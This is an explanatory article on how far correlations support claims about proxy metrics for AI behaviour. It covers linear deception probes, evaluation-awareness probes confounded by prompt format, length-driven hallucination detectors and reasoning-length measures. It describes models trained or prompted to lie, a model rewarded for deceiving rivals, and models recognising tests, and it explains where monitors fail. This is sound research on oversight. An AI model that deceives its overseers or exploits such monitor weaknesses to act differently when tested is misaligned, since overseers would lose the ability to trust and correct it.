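# Correlation and causation in proxy metrics for AI behaviour

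## What a proxy metric is, and the three claims a correlation can support

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. Overseers of AI systems depend on proxy metrics because they cannot directly observe the conditions that concern them most, such as an intention to deceive or evaluation awareness, which is a model's capacity to tell whether it is being tested or used. The unobserved condition is the metric's target state. Overseers have to decide how much to conclude from a number that tends to rise when the model misbehaves.

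### A monitor that scores deception

One such number is a deception score for each response a model gives. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built a monitor of this type for Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to produce the output. The monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

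score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Training sets the weights so that examples with one label score high and examples with the other score low.

To train the probe, Natarajan and colleagues took about 200 short factual statements and presented each one as the model's own response. They did this once under a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once under a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The response was the same both times, and they labelled each example by its prompt. They averaged the activations of one layer over the response, fitted the probe, and tested it on ten datasets of answers the model had written itself.

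They summarised the results with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Suppose two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. The probe reached 0.984 on a dataset in which prompts explicitly told the model to lie. It reached only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they have elsewhere indicated are false, so honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies.

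Other proxies come from the text a model writes, such as the length of its written reasoning, which people often take as a sign of how hard a problem was. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested that assumption on problems whose complexity the experimenters could set precisely. Length correlated somewhat with difficulty on problems close to the training data, but the correlation disappeared on problems with a different structure. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) points out that even where length and difficulty correlate, length alone cannot show whether a model is extending the same process or working in a different way.

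Another candidate is token entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. Earlier research had linked lying to higher entropy, so deception probes might have been detecting only entropy. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models and found that entropy did not explain the results of the probes tested. The correlation between probe score and entropy was at most 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the signal that entropy accounted for changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

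### Prediction, measurement and explanation

When a score and a behaviour correlate, people may have any of three claims in mind:

- The prediction claim is that the score and the behaviour go together in the cases examined.
- The measurement claim is that the score depends on the target state, and not on something that accompanies it.
- The explanatory claim is that the target state helps to produce the behaviour.

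A barometer shows how these claims differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes how a drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury and also makes a storm more likely. All three claims hold, because the reading predicts storms, it depends on air pressure, and air pressure helps to produce the weather. But the reading doesn't affect the weather. Changing it by hand wouldn't change the chance of a storm, and neither would the barometer jamming while the pressure falls.

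A proxy metric's score has to depend on the state it is named for, but it does not have to cause the behaviour it predicts. A pressure gauge meets this requirement because its reading depends on pressure. In a country with a rainy season, a calendar also predicts storms, but it is not a pressure gauge because the date does not depend on air pressure. Its predictions would fail in a climate with different seasons.

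The prediction claim is the easiest to support, but it applies to the narrowest range of cases. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets, but their original probe, trained on the factual statements, averaged 0.689 across all ten.

A score can also measure something that plays no part in the behaviour. A probe can detect information in a network even if the network's later computation never uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common error of this kind as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. For example, researchers might show that a probe can decode a concept, then report that the network computes with it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish claims about behaviour, functional impact and causal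 mechanism. They ask each study to match its evidence to its claim, rather than to meet the highest standard. That seems right for monitors too. If a score only helps a reviewer choose which transcripts to read first, the prediction claim is enough, as long as new transcripts resemble the old ones.

### What "cause" means here

The explanatory claim needs a definition of cause. The most useful one here is the interventionist account, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed in different versions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains what counts as the right way. The intervention must fix the value of X by itself, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X. A drug trial breaks this condition if the act of giving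 a pill makes patients feel better. The intervention must also be independent of the other causes of Y. Someone who sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure breaks this condition, because air pressure also affects storms and the needle will still correlate with them.

Pearl's notation distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm when someone observes a low barometer reading, and it is higher than the usual probability of a storm. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability when someone forces the reading low, and it is the same as the usual probability.

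Neural networks suit this account because researchers can set their internal values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and its inputs as a causal model whose variables are the activations, so forcing an activation to a given value has a definite result. Steering (adding a direction to the activations) and ablation (removing one) are experiments of this type. Overwriting the probe's final score changes only the measurement, like pushing the needle.

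### Four ways to get the same correlation

Without an intervention, all one has is the correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle about what must lie behind it, published after his death in 1956. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events A and B are correlated, then either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C "screens off" A from B, which means that once we know whether C occurred, also knowing whether A occurred doesn't help us predict B.

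Reichenbach illustrated common causes with two actors who eat together. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has a 0.8 probability of falling ill on those nights and 0.1 on others. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, whereas independent illnesses would coincide on only 2.9%. But when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.877, not 1. The correlation points to a common cause in general but does not establish that it operated on a particular night. Similarly, if high scores and false answers are correlated, an overseer looking at one high score and one false answer cannot be sure that a common cause produced both.

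The principle has exceptions. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate over time with no causal link between them. Even where the principle holds, it does not identify the actual causal arrangement, and four arrangements matter for a proxy metric.

Ideally, as with a barometer, the target state causes both the score and the behaviour. For example, an intention to deceive would leave a trace in the activations and also lead to a lie. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes capture intent rather than content because, across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. This does not establish that the probes capture intent, because changing the prompts changes the role and situation they describe as well as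 the model's supposed intention, and the probes could be responding to the role or situation.

In one of the researchers' own examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who was told to protect the company, even if that meant leaving things out. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

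A confounder is a third factor that influences both the score and the label, so the two can correlate even if the target state is absent. Kumar put 1,000 factual questions to Gemma 3 models under honest and deceptive prompts, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. If the probe depended on successful lying, it should have scored these cases differently from real lies, yet for the largest model the AUROC was 0.998 on the correct answers and 1.000 on the lies. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime". This could be an unsuccessful intention to deceive, or equally the presence of a certain kind of instruction, which would produce high scores and false answers whether or not the model had anything that could be called an intention. Gupta and colleagues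 list other possible confounders, including high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas and negative sentiment.

The behaviour can also cause the score. A model's activations at the end of a response reflect the words it has just written, so a probe applied there may be detecting the lie in the text. Natarajan and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out the last five tokens of each response, so that the probe was applied to "The blue whale is the…" without the word that makes the statement true or false. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, provides a clearer case. Its probes scored the work of Gemini agents by replaying the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading that model's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. Gemini's internal state could affect this score only through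 the transcript, so the probe is a promising lie detector for text, but the result doesn't directly support a measurement claim about that internal state.

Finally, the correlation may come from how someone chose the cases. Reichenbach's principle concerns common causes, but two independent factors also become correlated if one looks only at cases selected on a common effect, something that both influence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive and 100 have high scores, with no relation between the two. Ten will be both, 90 high-scoring but honest, 90 deceptive but low-scoring, and 810 neither. If a team treats every disagreement between score and label as a labelling error and discards it, 820 responses remain and the score seems to detect deception perfectly. If the team instead studies an incident file holding only responses that scored high or turned out to be deceptive, 10%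 of the high scorers and 100% of the low scorers are deceptive, so a high score seems to indicate honesty.

Real studies are rarely this crude, but they do choose which responses to include. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) removed ambiguous responses before testing its probes. This made the labels cleaner, but it may also have made the test easier than what a deployed monitor would face. Kumar kept the awkward correct answers specifically to avoid selection bias, and the comparison with real lies would have been impossible without them.

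### Why nobody has labels for the target state

Researchers cannot label the target state itself, partly for conceptual reasons. Gupta and colleagues observe that intention has no agreed formal definition, since it involves goals, beliefs and what an agent would have done in other circumstances. "Awareness" covers several different capacities. Researchers training a probe therefore label something related instead. Natarajan and colleagues labelled by instruction, and *AgentDecept* labelled by judged output. A third option is to label by the setting in which the experimenter places the model.

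*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If we train a probe to detect the true bit using only conversations with allies, the labels cannot determine whether the probe has learned the true bit or the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites. There, on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth.

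An AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because in this game the two are always opposites when the model faces a rival. The low score therefore does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, the probe recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the true bit from the prescribed answer may not account for the whole improvement. The result also does not show that the model uses the bit, because the probe may be detecting only a copy of it from the prompt.

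Jayabahu could separate the two labels because the game set the true bit in advance. Researchers have no such preset value for an intention to deceive, which is one reason they still dispute the labels in deception datasets.

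## Prompt format and answer length as hidden common causes

Labels for evaluation awareness have a similar weakness, because researchers often assign them by a prompt's origin. Questions from a published benchmark count as evaluation, and messages from real chats count as deployment. A probe can learn to separate these groups almost perfectly, but benchmark questions also tend to be longer and more neutral in tone than chat messages, and many are multiple-choice. A probe that responds to any of these features will score well whether or not the model has recognized that it is being tested.

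### Separating context from format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by varying two things independently. One was the context of a prompt, meaning whether its purpose is to test the model or to get help from it. The other was its format, which could be a rigid benchmark template or free-form text. Crossing them gives four sets of prompts:

- Benchmark-format evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard sets of knowledge, science and arithmetic questions.
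- Casual deployment prompts were the first messages that users sent in ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
- Casual evaluation prompts were the opening turns of conversations in MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.
- Benchmark-format deployment prompts were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

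Length was another possible shortcut, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages only 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each set with similar length distributions. This procedure, called histogram matching, makes length a poor guide to the label without assuming anything about how length affects activations. It covered only these two sets, and the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

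Devbunova then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, as in earlier research, while the paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the percentage of each set that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

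| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified none of the original ShareGPT messages as evaluation, but 94.5% of the multiple-choice rewrites. Results at other layers were nearly identical. The rewriting model had sometimes filled in an answer by mistake, which might have affected the probe. Removing these answers raised the share of rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. Tone does not explain the difference, because the probe classified almost none of the messages as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in formal, academic language but left them free-form.

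The 0% on MuTual is weaker evidence. MuTual asks a model to reason about a whole conversation, but an opening turn alone contains no such task, so it is unclear what a model could recognise as a test. Devbunova describes this set as a proxy for conversational evaluation.

### Testing the repair

Training on all four sets (decorrelated training) removes the correlation between format and label, so a probe can no longer succeed by detecting multiple-choice templates. The false-positive rate on rewritten messages fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the paired probe "successfully learns the underlying concept".

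Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so the test prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts. Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation set does. A probe that detected only whether the content came from ShareGPT would therefore classify all four sets correctly. The activations probably contain enough information to do this, because people ask chatbots about different topics from those in school science questions or MuTual's dialogues. Length could also help, since nobody had matched the MuTual turns for length. The perfect score on MuTual is, if anything, a reason to suspect that the probe detects the source, because the opening turn of a dialogue shows little sign of being a test and plenty of signs of where it came from.

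Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from outside the four sets, drawn from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. All 920 are evaluation prompts, but both probes classified them all as deployment. Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. It is also evidence against the idea that the paired probe learned to detect evaluation in general, though not decisive evidence, because a bare harmful request may resemble a real user's message. A stronger test would use new data sources for all four combinations of context and format.

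Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, came closer to this by building a probe without benchmark data. They used 16 pairs of prompts with contrasting openings, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and averaged the differences in activations between the two prompts in each pair to get a direction. The openings are alike in length and layout, so the direction could not have come from the contrast between benchmark templates and chat messages. When they used this direction to score 100 real chat messages and 100 prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models.

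This is some evidence that the probe generalises from explicit statements about evaluation to real benchmark prompts. But the test compared chat messages with benchmark prompts, so the scores could differ because of format even though format played no part in training. At several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the AUROC also fell below 0.5, which means that the probe scored benchmark prompts as more like deployment than the chats. In the largest model, the last-token score separated the groups well in the earliest layers (AUROC about 0.8) and then fell to around chance. A judgement about the situation would probably take more processing, so the early signal may reflect surface features of the text. Steering with the direction made some models mention being tested more often, but this doesn't show what the score responds to in ordinary prompts.

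### When format is evidence for the model too

A more charitable interpretation of the standard probe is that format affects the score by changing the target state. A person who received a multiple-choice question with no greeting or explanation would probably suspect a test, and a model might do the same. If so, the probe's apparent errors about the prompt would be correct readings of the model's state. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, which may not match what the model takes the prompt to be.

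*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this interpretation. The researchers gave Devbunova's four sets to 32 open models and asked each model to classify the prompts as evaluation or deployment. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with a best of 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, where format and context go together. The AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, fell from 0.644 to 0.491. It classified more than 90% of the benchmark-format evaluation prompts correctly but almost none of the benchmark-format deployment prompts, which is the same mistake the standard probe made.

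The 94.5% figure is therefore ambiguous. It shows that the standard probe does not track the true context of a prompt, but the probe may still represent the model accurately. Evaluation awareness is the capacity to tell tests from real use. A model that treats every multiple-choice question as a test has little of this capacity, and a high AUROC on ordinary datasets would exaggerate it. But a probe that follows format might still give the right answer to an overseer who only wants to know whether the model treated one particular prompt as a test.

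The models' own classifications also do not establish what the probes detect. Nayan and colleagues report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' classifications below chance. The probes may have detected awareness that the models did not express, or some other difference between the data sources that survived the rewriting.

### Answer length as a hallucination detector

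The experimenter chooses a prompt's format, but an answer's length depends on the question, the model and what the model has already written. This makes it harder to work out what role length plays in a correlation.

Hallucination detectors illustrate the problem. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, and many detectors look for signs of uncertainty. To compute semantic entropy, for example, a detector samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such methods with simply counting tokens on three question-answering datasets and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

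The average length of several sampled answers predicted hallucination with a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Eigenscore, a more complex method based on how much the model's internal states vary between samples, reached 0.747 and 0.694. Semantic entropy did somewhat better than length, at 0.773 and 0.732. Eigenscore correlated very strongly with length (0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral), and semantic entropy less so (0.436 and 0.631). *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that the sophisticated methods may mainly be detecting length. The correlations could also arise if a model writes longer answers when it is uncertain.

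Length also affected the labels in much of the earlier research. Many studies had decided whether an answer was correct using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counted anything below 0.3 as a hallucination. ROUGE penalises extra words. Suppose that the reference answer has three words and a model gives a correct 20-word answer that includes all three in order. Recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, is 3/3 = 1. Precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference, is 3/20 = 0.15. The version of ROUGE used here combines them as follows:

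2 × (0.15 × 1) / (0.15 + 1) = 0.26

The correct answer counts as a hallucination because it is long, so any detector whose score rises with length will seem to have flagged it correctly.

The researchers confirmed the effect by lengthening Mistral's answers with repeated sentences, which added no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964. When they replaced the ROUGE labels with a language model's judgements, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral on the same dataset fell from 0.873 to 0.669. The language model was the better standard because it agreed with human annotators much more closely than ROUGE did on a sample of 200 answers. But length still predicted hallucination under the language model's labels, so the ROUGE artefact cannot be the whole explanation.

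### Why longer answers contain more errors

A longer answer has more places to go wrong. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty with token count. They examined length most closely on RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked every passage that the source documents contradicted or did not support. A response counted as hallucinated if it had at least one such passage. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, and token count predicted hallucination better than any of the uncertainty measures, with an AUROC of 0.75.

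A constant error rate per sentence could produce a pattern like this. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, then 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would contain at least one, even though the model would be no less reliable per sentence in the longer responses. A reviewer could still use token count to find bad responses, but it would not measure the model's uncertainty.

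To check whether the uncertainty measures depended on length, Agnimo and colleagues tested them separately within each fifth of the responses, grouped by length. Token count dropped to an AUROC of 0.54–0.57, at least partly because responses in the same fifth differ little in length. For Mistral 7B, a measure based on the overall probability of the response stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth, so length differences between the fifths cannot explain its success. For both Llama 2 models, the same measure was near or below chance. Agnimo and colleagues found no recurring dependence on length across the measures they studied.

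This is compatible with *The Illusion of Progress*, which addressed a different question. A score can correlate strongly with length and still provide further information about errors. The studies also used different models, and RAGTruth's responses are much longer than typical answers to trivia questions.

The question can affect both the length of an answer and whether it contains errors. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) evaluated six models on 856 chest X-rays, asking each model for a general description, a yes-or-no answer about one finding and a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations). Across all responses, length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782. But requests for a diagnosis produced long answers that nearly always contained errors, while yes-or-no questions produced short answers with far fewer. Within each question type, the AUROC was 0.789 for diagnoses,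 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, where length predicted hallucination no better than chance.

The AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses holds the type of question fixed but still combines six models, so most of the apparent effect of length could be a difference between one model, BiomedCLIP, and the rest. BiomedCLIP reports matches from a fixed list of findings instead of composing text. Its answers to the diagnosis question averaged 128 characters, and 79.1% contained hallucinations. The other five models each averaged at least 1,399 characters and hallucinated at least 96.5% of the time. These rates imply that about two-thirds of the answers without hallucinations came from BiomedCLIP. If its answers were always the shortest, and length were otherwise unrelated to hallucination, the AUROC would still be about 0.77.

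Wang and Li also report a separate AUROC for each model, ranging from 0.712 to 0.908, but each of these figures combines the three types of question. Isolating the effect of length would require holding both the model and the type of question fixed.

### Adjusting for length with a partial correlation

Dividing responses into groups requires enough responses in every group. A common alternative is the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly a score S and a label Y would correlate if length L did not vary:

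r(S,Y | L) = [r(S,Y) − r(S,L) × r(Y,L)] / √[(1 − r(S,L)²) × (1 − r(Y,L)²)]

Here r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. The numerator subtracts the correlation that length alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result to allow for the variation that length does not explain. One gets the same answer by fitting one straight line that predicts the score from length and another that predicts the label from length, then correlating their errors.

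Suppose that a score and a label correlate at 0.40, and that each correlates with answer length at 0.60. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 between them. The partial correlation, controlling for length, is (0.40 − 0.36)/√(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06. The score looked moderately useful, but it has almost no correlation with the label after controlling for length.

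The formula removes only straight-line relationships. If errors become more common up to a certain length and then level off, part of length's influence will remain after the adjustment. The result also depends on which variable one holds fixed, as a study of an uncertainty score that takes less computation shows.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, calculated a model's confidence from the first meaningful token of its answer. They took the 100 most probable candidates for that token, computed their entropy H, and defined confidence as 1 − H/log 100. The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. On two sets of factual questions and three small models, this score predicted whether answers were correct with a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that required ten extra samples per question.

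Confidence correlated with answer length at between −0.11 and −0.25, so longer answers tended to start less confidently. After Gabriel and Wang adjusted for whether the answer was correct, the correlation shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on one dataset. On the other, it remained as large as −0.18 for two of the models, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This adjustment shows whether confidence varies with length among equally correct answers. Testing whether length explains the score's success would require checking whether confidence still predicts correctness among answers of equal length.

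The unadjusted correlations are more reassuring on that point, because length can contribute only r(S,L) × r(Y,L) to the correlation between score and correctness. Since r(S,L) is no larger than 0.25, length would contribute only 0.10 if its correlation with correctness were 0.40. The model also produces the first token before the rest of the answer, so the answer's length cannot have influenced the score, although the question might have influenced both.

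### Reasoning length as a sign of effort

The experiments on reasoning length in *Performative Thinking?* used mazes because their difficulty can be measured exactly, as the number of steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve them. The researchers trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a step-by-step record of A* solving it. The model learned to write a similar record before giving its path.

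On new mazes from the generator used in training, the model found a valid path 80% of the time. The researchers also tested it on 100 grids with no walls, which should be the easiest problems, and it solved five. On some, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

*Performative Thinking?* suggests why length followed difficulty only on mazes similar to those in training. On familiar types of maze, the model roughly reproduces the records it has learned, which happen to be longer for harder mazes. If so, length would be least reliable as a measure of effort on novel problems, where an overseer has the fewest other ways to judge effort.

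It is unclear how far this applies to large reasoning models. The maze model was small and learned to imitate one algorithm, and it failed on 95% of empty grids, so it may simply have broken down on them. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* examined six much larger reasoning models and found that harder problems did tend to produce longer reasoning. The study focused on a different quantity, the directness of the model's internal path, and its findings show how much adjusting for length can change a result.

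As a model writes, its activations at a given layer trace a path. Directness is the distance between the path's first and last points divided by the path's total length, so it is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that ends where it started. On 500 competitive programming problems, directness and difficulty had a median correlation of −0.73 across the six models. This correlation does not by itself show that difficulty makes the path less direct.

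Longer paths are less direct even when nothing else about them changes. If someone takes steps in random directions, their average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Dividing that distance by the length of the path gives a directness of roughly 1/√N for N steps, which is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems led to longer reasoning, so their paths would have looked less direct anyway.

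The researchers fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of length, then correlated the residuals with problem difficulty. For reasoning models on programming problems, this changed the median correlation from −0.73 to +0.41, so among solutions of similar length, those to harder problems tended to have more direct paths. In comparable models without reasoning training, the adjusted correlation was close to zero (−0.04). The difference between the two groups was much smaller on mathematics (medians of +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for the others) and almost disappeared on logic puzzles (+0.26 and +0.24). On programming problems, the difference remained under four ways of correcting for length, but its size varied, so the change of sign is more reliable than the exact figure of +0.41.

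Both correlations describe the data correctly. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning, and longer reasoning lowers directness, so difficulty affects directness through length. The correlation of −0.73 includes this indirect effect, and the correlation of +0.41, which is adjusted for length, leaves it out. The unadjusted correlation is the one to use for predicting a path's directness from the problem's difficulty, while the adjusted one is more useful for finding out whether the model works differently on hard problems.

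### When adjustment removes the signal

Adjusting for length is appropriate when length is a confounder, as it was with the ROUGE labels, but it can be a serious mistake when length is an effect of the target state. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests two ways hallucinations could make answers longer. A model that has made a false statement may add detail to keep its answer coherent, and one early error may lead to others. In either case, adjusting for length also removes some of the evidence of the error.

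The correlations alone cannot show which case applies. In the earlier example, the score and label had a correlation of 0.40, and each had a correlation of 0.60 with length. Suppose now that the target state influences all three, correlating at 0.63 with the score, 0.63 with the label and 0.95 with length, and that length influences neither the score nor the label. The observed correlations would be the same, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40 and 0.63 × 0.95 is about 0.60. The partial correlation would again be about 0.06. But here the score is a reasonable measure of the target state, and it seems worthless only because length is an even better one. Statisticians call the mistake of controlling for length in this case over-adjustment.

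Adjusting for length can also create a correlation where there was none. Suppose a score and an error label are uncorrelated, but both errors and whatever raises the score make answers longer. If the score and the label each correlate with length at 0.60, their partial correlation is (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.56, so a high score would seem to indicate accuracy. Selecting cases by something that both factors influence has the same effect.

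To choose between these possibilities, researchers need to know how the score changes when length changes but content does not. The repetition experiment tested this for ROUGE. For a deception score, researchers could add true but unnecessary detail to honest answers and see whether the score rises. If it does, length is influencing the score, and training a new probe on honest and deceptive answers of matched length would be a better remedy than a statistical correction. If it doesn't, and the model's lies still tend to be longer than its honest answers, lying may be making the answers longer, and the unadjusted correlation is probably the fairer measure of the score.

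## What lie and deception detectors respond to

Researchers have to decide which answers are deceptive before they can match honest and deceptive answers for length. Most define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. They can check whether a statement is false but can't observe what the model believes, so they have to infer its beliefs when they label a lie-detection dataset.

### A lie requires a belief

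Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, and its output would be the same in all three cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting.

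Deception also involves a purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice has probably learned a similar habit. To tell habit from strategy, researchers would have to vary the evidence the model has about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

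Many deception datasets use prompts to make models lie, but the resulting answers may not be lies. A model playing a dishonest character may be following an instruction to write fiction, without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so an answer that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be honest in context.

Showing that a model believes something contrary to what it said is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that are detectable in at least some setting. The lies that matter most to an overseer may not be detectable in any setting.

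### What the training examples tie to the truth

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. One common method is to label examples by instruction, as Natarajan and colleagues did. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label matches actual lying, if the two instructions are equally common and the situation calls for a lie:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

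Here d_honest is the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive is the rate under the deceptive one. Kumar found 29–41% correct answers under deceptive instructions. If the model never lied under honest instructions, the label would match actual lying in roughly 80–85% of cases. In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that could not be lies because they stated no value for the secret bit, and probes could still distinguish the two instructions.

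Other researchers train probes on true and false statements, with no instruction to deceive. But developers train models to be truthful, so a true statement is usually also more probable and more consistent with what the model is supposed to do. Wording can matter too, and Natarajan and colleagues cite Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's finding that some early truth probes misclassified negated versions of their own training statements. A third approach uses role-play in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, but the probe may learn to recognise a certain kind of story instead of deception.

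Good results on familiar data do not show which of these things a probe has learned. In Jayabahu's game, where the model should tell allies the true value of a secret bit and rivals the false one, two probes for the same model both classified the ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in the system prompt of their training conversations.

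The model's behaviour also affects a probe's score. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B on the game twice, with different step and batch sizes. One version learned to lie to rivals every time, and a probe trained on its ally conversations scored 0.056 for the truth. The other version learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the score was 0.815. These results don't show whether the inverted probe was responding to the model's own planned answer or to the answer the game calls for, because the two are identical when a model always lies to rivals.

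### True and false answers from the same persona

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested how much existing probes depend on such associations. They wrote short system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five are fictional, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each of three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a persona and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. For example, the assistant said that the 1969 Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist persona said that the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

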